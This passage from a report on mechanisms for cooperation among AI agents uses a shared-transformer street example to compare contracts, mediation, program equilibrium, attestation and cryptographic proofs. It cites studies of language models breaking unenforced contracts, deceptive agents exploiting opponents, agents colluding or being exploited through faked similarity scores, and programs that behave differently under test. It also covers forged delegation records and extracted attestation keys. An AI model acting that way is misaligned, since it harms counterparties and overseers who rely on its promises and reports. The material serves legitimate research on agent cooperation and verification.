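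The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about sharing the returns on an investment, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracting, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents voted to choose one. A chosen contract took effect only if every player signed it.

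The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. The public goods column uses the same scale for the payoffs in that game. Of the four games, the public goods game is the most like the street.

| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game | All four games after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.33 | 0.992 |
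| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | 0.17 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' partners too | 0.227 | 0.10 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.47 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

The margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap, so their order is uncertain. Contracting leads much more clearly in the public goods game, where 94% of the contracts the models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did.

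The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, this switching drives out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. With repetition, mediation or contracting, it drives out the models that handle the mechanism badly, and cooperation becomes almost complete.

Average scores also don't show which agents gain. Under contracting, the Gemini model without reasoning scored 1.138, more than full cooperation would give, while Claude scored 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude averaged less than it would have if everyone had defected, although its results there varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". A household with such an agent could end up worse off with a contract than without one.

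Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that the ranking reflects "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and act on it. A contract states the new payoffs outright. Under mediation, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Under reputation, it has to guess what other agents' histories imply.

Some evidence supports this. Agents cooperated less with the fuller record than with the short one, and under reputation they expressed uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their decisions. But when Tewolde and colleagues lowered the chance of another round, cooperation under reputation tended to rise, even though the agents then had less to gain from protecting their reputations. That result fits less well with the idea that they were working out their incentives at all. No experiment varied legibility on its own. Tewolde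 and colleagues also note that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging one another, so reputation might have ranked higher under a different design.

### From three players to a street

No game in *CoopEval* had more than three players, which seriously limits its use in planning for 100. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on larger groups. The researchers asked three models to write strategies as computer code, some with a selfish attitude and some with a collective one. A population of 512 agents then played 20-round games in groups, and agents that earned less tended to copy those that earned more. Each agent could see how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones.

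In the public goods game, groups of four achieved 65% of the possible gain in welfare and groups of 64 achieved 4%. With a shared resource that could run out, such as a forest, the figures were 91% and 15%. Players in these games interacted repeatedly but couldn't see who had done what, like neighbors who can see the load on their street's transformer but not whose car caused it. Repetition's score of 0.992 after selection is therefore a poor predictor of cooperation among 100 households.

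The effect of selection also depends on whom people compare themselves with. In Huynh and colleagues' game, the player who pays least always earns the most in their group. When they simulated copying within a single group of six, the model that paid least took over. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the resulting groups met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. But in a mixed population of 30, a model that paid exactly its share won at moderate and high risk. Free-riding could therefore spread through a street if residents copy whichever neighbour has the lowest bill.

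### Agents that expect to act alike

AI agents have another reason to cooperate that people rarely have, because two of them may run on the same model. If two agents are certain to make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, they get 2 points each by cooperating or 1 point each by defecting, so cooperating is better. This reasoning is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence of what its partner will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the agent's choice does not cause its partner's.

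Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, calculate when partial similarity makes cooperation the better choice. Let *b* be the chance that a partner switches to defection if you do. Defecting then earns 3 − 2*b* on average and cooperating earns 2, so cooperation is better when *b* is above one half. The same calculation for the street gives a threshold of about one third, since each neighbour who also switches costs the household another 3p.

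Nine models then played the prisoner's dilemma after being given a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% because it treated its partner as a separate decision-maker. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in games with more than two players.

The larger problem is that the models cooperated about as much whether the score supposedly reflected moral reasoning, general knowledge or everyday interests. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random dice and coin tosses. When Kundu and colleagues used real scores, those from moral and personality tests recovered about 72% of the possible gain, but those from a hard exam recovered almost none. Anyone who can fake a high score could exploit such agents. Similarity can also help sellers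 collude, so for now it is a weak basis for protecting a transformer and a reason to closely monitor agents from the same manufacturer.

### A levy on peak charging

On this evidence, the street's best option is a contract. Suppose every household agrees to pay £1.20 if it charges at the peak, split equally among the other 99. Suppose also that every meter is accurate and every payment goes through. If *k* other households charge at the peak, a household that also charges then gets £1 − £0.03 × (*k* + 1) − £1.20, and one that waits gets −£0.03 × *k*. In either case, the household also receives £1.20 × *k*/99 from the others.

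| Other households charging at the peak | Payoff from charging | Payoff from waiting | Gain from charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −£0.23 | £0 | −£0.23 |
| 50 | −£1.12 | −£0.89 | −£0.23 |
| 99 | −£2.00 | −£1.77 | −£0.23 |

Charging used to gain a household 97p and now loses it 23p, whatever the others do. Any levy above 97p would make charging a loss. When everyone waits, nobody pays the levy. The money goes to the other households because refunding part of it to the household that paid would slightly weaken the deterrent.

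A levy of £1.20 is right only if peak charging is worth about £1 to everybody. A household that valued it at £1.50 would pay the levy and charge, even though this did £3 of damage. If needs vary, a levy of £2.97 is better. Only households that value the slot at more than £3 would then charge, and each of the other 99 would receive 3p, which exactly covers its share of the damage. The care worker could still charge before a night shift without leaving the neighbours worse off.

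### When some households stay out

The levy works less well if joining is optional. A member that left and charged at six would be 97p better off, so households face the original dilemma again when deciding whether to join. If ten households leave, each remaining member loses 30p, but members still do better than they would with no levy until 67 households have left.

*CoopEval*'s rule that a contract needs every signature solves this in theory. If the other 99 households have signed, one that refuses restores the old outcome and loses £2, so it signs. *Wireless Power Transfer with Information Asymmetry* (2019) uses a similar all-or-none rule to get devices to share the cost of a transmitter, but acknowledges that irrational users may make it fragile. If each of 100 agents independently has a 99% chance of signing, all of them will sign only 37% of the time. Huynh and colleagues saw similar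 fragility when they put one Qwen3 agent, which tended to skip the last payment, in a group with five Gemini agents. The group met its target in only 11 of 30 games, although groups made up entirely of the Gemini model always met theirs.

The street could instead start the levy once 90 households have signed. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) shows why this tends to produce only the minimum number of contributors. A participant contributes only if its contribution turns failure into success. A household saves £1.70 by signing if exactly 89 neighbours have signed, but gains 97p by staying out if 90 have. Every household would like to be one of the ten that stay out, and if too many hold back, the levy never starts.

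The remaining option is to make the levy a condition of using the network, so that nobody connected to it can opt out. This needs somebody with authority over all 100 connections, presumably the network operator or its regulator. But the operator may have no reason to impose the levy if it can pass the cost of a new transformer on to its customers.

### Which mechanism for which setting

The choice of mechanism depends mostly on how many parties there are, whether they will meet again and whether anyone can move money between them. Tewolde proposes publishing what each mechanism requires on these points, along with its known failures, on a "mechanism card".

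| Mechanism | Where it suits | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Two or three parties that meet often, with no known end, such as neighbouring bus depots | Breaches just before a party leaves; long retaliation after one mistake; familiar behaviour under new names |
| Reputation | Many parties that seldom meet twice, such as drivers at public chargers | Newcomers defect at once; agents treat partners with good records no better than strangers |
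| Mediation | Parties that can hand the same decision to one scheduler, as with routes or charging times | Fewer agents delegate; the scheduler often resorts to its fallback plan |
| Contracting | Measurable conduct, and harm that money can make good | Many households pay the levy every night; members leave; the same households always lose; the load moves to the next street |
| Similarity | Pairs of agents with well-tested, closely matching behaviour, where little is at stake | Agents cooperate just as much when the score is random |

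A levy that raises a lot of money may be failing to move charging off the peak. On a street where every household valued a peak slot at £1, a working levy would raise nothing. Steady income therefore means that the levy is too low, that some households need the evening slot more than the operator assumed, or that their agents are not responding to the price. The operator can find out which by raising the levy for a few weeks and checking which cars still charge at six.

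## Making an agent's promises binding

The levy on peak charging works only if a household that charges at six pays it. Otherwise an agent that signs at noon still gains 97p by charging at six, and the other agents can predict this, so they have little reason to wait either. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, where contracting produced the most cooperation, the software applied every signed contract automatically. A real street needs an equivalent way to enforce signed contracts.

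The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up some of their options. A household that lets the network operator lock its charger until nine loses a choice, but its neighbours can now count on it not to charge before then. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that a commitment has value only if the other parties believe it will hold. It must therefore remove or penalise the tempting option, and others must be able to see that it does.

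### Agents that break their contracts

Current models often break promises that nothing enforces. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had models act as customer or supplier under a catering contract, over 11 weeks that alternated between payment and delivery. Each model was told to maximise its own payoff and played against a program that kept the contract until the model broke it. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Among suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42% of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A reference program that always tried to comply failed in 3%.

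The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. Telling them not to defect first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3% and 13%, but they also earned less. As with price-fixing, the other side cannot rely on such a prompt, because whoever writes it profits from the breach.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested what happens when agents can write enforceable terms. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured tiles, and each could promise to pay for some of the other's moves. Without a contract, six older or smaller models broke an average of 32% of these promises, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen3 model. The researchers then let the two copies negotiate a contract before moving. In one version, code carried out the agreed payments. In another,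 a separate model read the negotiation and decided which payments it covered.

On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with coded terms and 46% with terms in ordinary language. The game enforced both kinds of contract, and they covered about the same number of tiles. But players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often because they thought the contract already covered those trades. Most models played each board only once under each contract type, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results still suggest that agents need to know both exactly what they have agreed to and that the agreement will hold.

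### What can stand behind a promise

People mostly rely on law to make promises binding. Someone who breaks a contract may have to pay compensation, which makes promises between strangers believable. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) note in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. Even if they are, no household will sue over a sum as small as 97p.

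A deposit avoids the lawsuit because the household pays in advance and loses money from its account at each breach. The penalty has to allow for breaches that nobody notices. If the meter catches four breaches in five, a £1.20 penalty costs the household 96p per breach on average, a penny less than it gains by charging, so the penalty would have to be at least £1.22. A household also can't lose more than its remaining deposit, so if it has only 50p left, it has little reason to keep its promise.

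Someone must hold the deposits and decide when to take money from them. A smart contract gives this job to a program on a shared ledger, usually a blockchain, which many computers maintain together so that no single party can stop a payment. When the meter shows a car charging at six, the program sends £1.20 to the neighbours without anyone's approval. But the program controls only what is on the ledger, so it cannot switch off the charger, and it will act on a false meter reading as if it were true.

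The households could instead delegate the decision to a mediator, such as a central scheduler, but then they need a way to bind the mediator to its own promise. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the scheduler receives bids of £2 and 50p for an evening slot. It should charge the winner 50p, but if it keeps the revenue, it can profit by inventing a bid of £1.95 and charging that instead, and the winner cannot tell that the bid is fake.

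These devices mostly penalise a breach or move money after it, whereas Ciliberto and colleagues propose to block it beforehand. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels that an agreed procedure has rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can act only through its tools. With each request, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and a small program checks the proof before the action is carried out. The agent cannot book an unrated hotel that pays it a commission, because no valid proof exists. Once the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases the agency's €300 fee without asking the family. If the visa is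 refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even if the agent is hostile, provided that the Airlock describes its tools correctly and nothing bypasses it. They have not measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to be useful. The design also covers only one agent under one contract. On the street, an Airlock could control each charger's switch, but a household could bypass it by plugging its car into an ordinary socket.

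| Device | Best use on the street | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Making the levy a condition of connection; holding manufacturers liable for faulty agents | Disputes over small sums |
| Deposit | Collecting the nightly levy | Breaches that go unseen or pay more than the deposit |
| Smart contract | Settling payments when nobody trusts one account holder | Anything that happens off the ledger |
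| Mediator | Scheduling many cars together | A mediator with something to gain by cheating |
| Check before each action | Firm limits, such as a maximum load | Actions that bypass the check |
| Open source code | Agreements between two agents of different makes | Owners who publish one program and run another |

### Programs that read each other

Of the devices for making promises binding, revealing source code is the hardest for people to imitate. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

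In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The table shows the points earned by the player whose program is on the left.

| Your program | Against an exact-copy program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
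|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the other player has submitted the exact-copy program, you earn 2 by submitting it too. It defects against any other program, so you would earn at most 1 by submitting something else. Two exact-copy programs are therefore in equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

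This scheme is fragile because the programs cooperate only if their texts match exactly. If one manufacturer renames a variable, both programs defect and each player earns 1, even though the new name changes nothing else about how the program behaves. A dozen manufacturers would have to run identical code and update it at the same moment.

### Proofs and simulations

One fix is to check what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a set length and cooperates only if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no defector can exploit it.

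When two copies of DUPOC meet, each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This looks like an endless regress that should end in defection. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate.
2. If a short enough proof of S exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes S true.
3. The programs' own proof system can establish step 2.
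4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The copies find this proof, provided their length limit is high enough, and both cooperate.

The same argument, with cooperation and defection swapped, shows that CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects against its own copy, even though it sounds more trusting than DUPOC. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show that when the two programs meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so CUPOD earns nothing.

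Searching for proofs about real software is slow and often hopeless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. If both players submit this program, the simulated copy may start another simulation, but each level has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 levels on average. The last copy cooperates and all the others follow. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, the other program cooperates only 5% of the time, and the defector earns an average of 1.10 points, compared with 2 if both had submitted Oesterheld's program.

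An agent's chance of cooperating at random must stay below one half, or the other agent does better by defecting. This parallels the rule for repeated games, where cooperation requires at least an even chance of another round. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) extends the parallel to agents that watch simulations of their own interaction before they act. If each simulation has a fixed chance of containing another, the game is strategically equivalent to a repeated one, so agents can get some of the benefits of a long relationship from a single encounter.

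Larger groups are harder because simulations multiply when each program has to simulate several others, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes. In the street example, each run would start 99 more unless it randomly cooperated without simulating the others. The simulations would die out only if programs cooperated this way about 99% of the time, and a defector could then exploit them. Programs that use the same public random numbers can avoid this by all stopping at the same level of simulation.

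### How much commitment can achieve

In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved the commitment folk theorem, which covers games where two players can choose commitment devices that respond to each other. In these games, any pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it is feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guaranteed amount is 1 point.

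The theorem assumes that each device correctly reads and responds to the other, and that nobody can alter a device after choosing it. Critch and colleagues add that the devices follow fixed rules, but that players may choose among devices at random. Players can also decline to commit.

Equal cooperation, with 2 points each, meets both conditions. So does an arrangement in which both players cooperate 60% of the time and only the second player cooperates in the remaining 40%. The first player then averages 2.4 points and the second 1.2. Commitment makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee a fair one, and the theorem does not determine which of the many equilibria the players will reach.

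### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

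In a further experiment, copies of Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other in ten successive contests. After the first contest, each agent could see its opponent's previous code before writing its next program. Some agents aimed only to maximise their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving anyone, and some were allowed to deceive. The deceptive agents tried more often to exploit their opponents but did not earn much more than them. In a simulation where successful types spread, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the pure payoff-maximisers displaced both types.

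This is limited support for program equilibrium, because each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could reward or punish its opponent without reading any code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first contest, then relied increasingly on what their opponents had done.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with short documents in plain English. One player sees the other player's document, then decides whether to share a sum of money or take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the decision-maker's rule. Of nine strategies, sharing with anyone who would share in return did best, and always taking did worst. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of Claude's decisions, so the results did not depend much on which model read the documents.

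Writing strategies in plain English avoids the problem of matching texts, but it leaves room for misreading and manipulation. If two players will each share only if the other does, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their strategies. Glass found that the model reading the documents settled on sharing. More importantly, a household's agent could publish one strategy and follow another, which was impossible in Glass's setup because the same model also made every decision.

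### What blockchains taught

Blockchains have tested commitment devices against opponents with large sums at stake, and Sun and colleagues drew lessons from them for AI agents. The first is that the party that decides the order of transactions on a public ledger can see other people's commitments before they take effect and insert its own just before or after them. Suppose an agent is about to pay up to 80p for a charging slot on sale at 50p. That party could buy the slot first and resell it to the agent for 80p. Such profits are called maximal extractable value.

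Cryptography offers a partial defence. Each agent first publishes a scrambled version of its bid, which it cannot change later, and reveals the bid only after the bidding has closed. This also prevents an auctioneer from inventing a bid of £1.95 after seeing one of £2.

Second, penalties fail when the gain from a single breach can far exceed the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention an exploit that cost $20 million. Most systems at the time watched for breaches and punished them because proving correct conduct in advance was too slow. Cryptographic proofs that a model had run correctly made even a model the size of GPT-2 10 to 20 times slower.

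Later work has looked for ways around this that require less computation. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which protected Nvidia processors slowed language models by no more than 7%, although users then have to trust the chip. Ciliberto and colleagues' design checks only what the agent asks to do, so it needs no proof of how the model reasoned.

### Promising to forget

Secure hardware also lets an agent make a promise that people cannot keep, which is to forget something it has learned. Others can verify that the agent has forgotten it. Schlegel and Sun call this conditional recall.

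Their main example is a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. With conditional recall, a copy of the buyer's agent could read the information inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields a program even from the machine's owner. If the agent decides to buy, the seller gets the money and the buyer gets the information. If it declines, the environment deletes the copy and releases only the refusal. In the same way, the care worker's agent could show her shift rota to the scheduler to justify an evening slot, without leaving a record of when her house is empty.

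Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. Suppose a charging company serves the same customer on two days, and knows only that a charge is worth between nothing and £1 to the customer, with every value equally likely. If the company remembers the first day, it does best to ask 30p and then double the price for a customer who paid. Customers foresee this, so those who value a charge at less than 60p don't buy on the first day, and the company earns an average of 45p per customer over the two days. If it can show that it forgets each customer overnight, it can ask 50p on both days and earn an average of 50p.

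An agent's ability to forget does not necessarily benefit the people it deals with. Schlegel and Sun correctly present forgetting as a gain for the seller, but on the same figures the average customer's benefit falls from 32.5p to 25p, so the two sides together are worse off.

The promise also depends on secure hardware. Attackers have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by observing timing and memory use. Even without such an attack, the agent's final decision may reveal some of what it promised to forget. Forgetting can also conflict with oversight. If the scheduler deletes every reason it was given for allocating a slot, nobody can later check whether it treated the care worker fairly.

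### When binding promises do harm

A commitment can make a threat believable. Suppose a van depot on the same transformer publishes a program that will run all its chargers at six unless the households pay it £80. Doing so would cost the depot £10 and the households £90. If the depot could change its mind, the households might refuse to pay, but once the program is irrevocable, paying is cheaper. Schlegel and Sun suggest forgetting as a defence against threats that depend on reputation. In their example, if shopkeepers all visibly forget a gang's past violence, the gang has less reason to keep up a violent reputation. That would not stop the depot's program. A better remedy is for the network operator to limit the depot's evening load in advance, so that the depot cannot carry out its threat. Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest that services which enforce contracts could require approval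 or disclosure for some contracts.

Agents may also race to commit first. Two companies' agents, each acting for 50 households, might negotiate over how to divide the £200 that the street gains when everyone waits. The first to publish an irrevocable demand for £190 leaves the other with a choice between £10 and nothing. If both publish that demand at once, no deal is possible and the £200 is lost. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which agents learned to propose contracts that kept nearly all the gains for themselves, and expect agents to disrupt communications to commit first. The best answer is to collect sealed proposals, open them together and split the gains equally if they conflict. Agents then gain no advantage by committing early, and conflicting demands don't prevent a deal.

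A contract can be enforceable and still omit something important. In Sajja and Zimmermann's tests, the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but they included no clauses for contingencies such as a missed delivery unless prompted. The clauses they added when prompted did little to make the contracts easier to keep. On the street, a contract might lock the chargers every evening, with no exception for when a power cut the night before has left every battery empty. Ciliberto and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a separate agent that searches for cases that satisfy the terms but defeat their purpose, such as a flight and a hotel booked for different dates. Contract templates that people have already reviewed are a safer start, because 100 households need much the same exceptions.

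Open code gives no protection if its operator can replace it after others have inspected it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. Testing a program instead of reading it has the same weakness if the program can recognise a test. One remedy is to require evidence, when the agent acts, that it is still running the promised code. Where the harmful action passes through a single switch, controlling that switch is simpler because the household's choice of program then matters much less.

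Finally, a binding deal needs a way out for people such as the nurse whose agent mistakenly promised to charge last. Contracts that expire after a night or a month limit the damage, and a fee for leaving early lets people act on needs that nobody foresaw. The levy already serves as such a fee, but a locked charger would need an override button that imposes the same one.

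## Verifying whom an agent acts for and what it ran

To collect the levy on peak charging, the operator must know which household each agent acts for. Anyone relying on an agent's promises also needs to know that the household authorised those promises. If the agent's owner has promised to run a particular program, somebody has to check that the agent is running it. Familiar tools can establish an agent's identity and authority with little computation. Proving which program it ran is harder, and means trusting either a chip or a mathematical proof that takes a lot of computation to produce.

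### Keys, names and one household posing as ten

Nearly all of these tools rely on digital signatures. An agent's owner generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. To sign a message, software computes the message's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the message changes. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but producing a valid one without the private key would take impossibly long. If an agent signs "household 34 will wait until ten" and somebody changes the ten to a six before the message arrives, the check fails.

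A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain private key signed the message, but not who the holder is. The network operator could check each household's account once, then sign a statement linking the household's meter to a public key, for example that a certain key belongs to the meter at number 34. Other agents could check this statement without contacting the operator. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised formats for this purpose, including decentralised identifiers, which are names linked to public keys, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about whoever controls such a name.

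A household can generate ten pairs of keys and pose as ten households. If each household receives ten charging credits a month, it would collect a hundred. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and the usual defence is to tie each identity to something scarce. The street has 100 electricity meters, so the operator can issue one credential per meter. Public chargers serve drivers from anywhere, so their operators have no fixed list of users to issue credentials to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI can support each other, describes the defences for open communities as imperfect, partly because identity checks conflict with members' privacy.

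### Who authorised the agent

A household can digitally sign a statement of what its agent may do, as well as whom it acts for. For example, it might allow the agent to schedule charging and spend up to £2 a night until the end of March. Web services already use a standard called OAuth for this kind of limited access, as when someone lets a calendar app read their email without giving it their password.

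Verification gets harder when agents hire other agents. The household's agent might pass the job to a charging company's scheduler, which buys a demand forecast from a third firm's agent. If all 100 chargers start at six one evening, an investigator can't tell from a permission signed weeks earlier which firm's system sent the instruction, or whether the firm named above it in the chain really gave it the job.

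*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes a scheme for collecting this evidence. Each agent is hosted by a service, which the paper calls the deployer, that controls the agent's signing key. When the agent releases an output, the deployer's software hashes the output and signs a receipt containing the hash, the deployer's name, an expiry time and a random number that should never appear twice. The agent never holds the key, so someone who manipulates the agent cannot use it to alter the receipt.

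The recipient of an output looks up the deployer's public key in a registry, checks the signature and expiry time, and hashes the output again to see whether the hash matches. They also reject any receipt whose random number they have seen before, which stops an attacker from replaying an earlier instruction.

Liu and Yu compare three designs for recording the chain of delegation. In a signed linked list, each record includes a hash of the record above it, so anyone who removes or edits a record in the middle breaks the chain. A Merkle version includes one hash that summarises all the earlier records. In the co-signed design, the firm that delegates a task and the firm that accepts it sign the same statement about the delegation. Every record also includes its depth in the chain, which reveals whether somebody has left records out.

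### What one stolen key costs

The designs differ most when a thief has a firm's private key. The table shows whether a verifier would accept the thief's forgery.

| Stolen key and forgery | Linked list or Merkle | Co-signed |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractor's key, used to claim that some other firm hired it | Accepted | Rejected |
| Hiring firm's key, used to change its record after a subcontractor has linked to it | Rejected | Rejected |
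| One firm's key, used to rewrite a run of that firm's own records | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both firms' keys, used to invent a delegation | Accepted | Accepted |

Suppose a thief steals the forecasting firm's key and sends an instruction to start every charger, along with a false record that the network operator had delegated this task to the firm. In a linked list, the thief needs only the hash of one of the operator's records, which anyone who has seen the record can compute. The co-signed design also requires the operator's signature, so the operator's system must be online whenever another firm claims a delegation from the operator. If the system refuses or doesn't respond, the delegation fails. The chargers therefore need a safe default schedule for evenings when the operator's server is down.

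Even with co-signing, the thief can sign anything in the forecasting firm's own name until others stop accepting the key. In the prototype, each verifier keeps its own list of cancelled keys and has no mechanism for telling the others about a cancellation. It therefore matters how much each key controls. If a manufacturer signs for 40 chargers with a single key, a thief who steals it can switch on 280 kW, whereas a separate key in each charger would limit the thief to 7 kW.

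The scheme depends on the deployer's software, its private key, the registry that admits deployers, and the program that checks the evidence. Everything else, including the agents, may be hostile. If anyone could join the registry, a fake firm would look the same as a genuine one.

Liu and Yu tested the checking program on 27,000 altered chains, and it rejected them all. This shows that the program applies its rules, but they chose the alterations themselves, so someone else might still find a way past it. They then ran a live task in which one agent found another, which called a tool and wrote an answer with a small language model. Over 30 runs, the task took 813 milliseconds on average with co-signed evidence and 771 without any. It took 826 with the simpler linked list, so some of the difference is noise. On three servers in separate Amazon data centres, creating the evidence took under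 4 milliseconds and checking it about 5, not counting encrypted connections or secure key storage. These delays are negligible for an agent deciding when to charge a car.

### Running the program inside protected hardware

A signature does not stop an owner from publishing one program and running another, because the owner also controls the key. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor that the previous section described as a way for agents to forget. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program ran:

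1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. The machine's owner loads a program into the protected area, and the processor computes the program's hash.
3. The program runs there, while the processor encrypts its memory so that the owner cannot read the data.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the program's hash, the output and a random number that the other party has just sent. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report.
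5. The other party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

The method is fast enough for large models. The 7% figure that Schlegel and Sun cite for protected Nvidia processors comes from tests in 2024. Those tests included a model with 70 billion parameters, which hardly slowed down.

A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. If the street's scheduler is open source, any household can compile the code and compare hashes. If the scheduler is a company's private model, an auditor has to inspect it and publish the hash of the approved version. The households then have to trust the auditor as well as the chip.

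They also depend on who has physical access to the machine. In 2025, university researchers published several attacks on protected server processors from Intel and AMD. By placing cheap equipment between the processor and its memory, they accessed data that the hardware was meant to protect, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can attest that a program is running in protected hardware when it is running elsewhere. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

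The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre whose operator has no stake in the outcome, but it is much less reassuring when the machine's owner is under suspicion. A charging company that runs the street's scheduler on its own server has the access and possibly a motive, so the scheduler would be better on a machine hosted by an independent firm.

Owners keep their chargers at home, so they could try to extract the private key from the security chip inside. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, estimates that this costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars for an ordinary chip. A household that cheats every night gains 97p a night, or about £354 a year, so it has no reason to pay that much. A criminal might pay it for a key that controls every charger of one make.

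### Proving a model's answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. It can show that a model produced a given answer without revealing the model or, if necessary, the input. Allen and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This hides the weights but prevents the provider from switching to different ones later.
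2. The provider publishes the input or a commitment to it.
3. The provider runs the model and obtains the output.
4. Software turns the computation into equations and produces a short proof that the committed weights and input give this output.
5. Anyone can check the proof, usually with far less work than running the model would take.

The fourth step takes the most work. Additions and multiplications are easy to express as equations, but a neural network also uses operations such as replacing every negative number with zero. To prove which numbers are negative, the software may have to break each one into more than a hundred binary digits and account for them all. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), cites measurements in which proving an operation of this kind took 110 to 190 times as much work as proving one of ordinary arithmetic.

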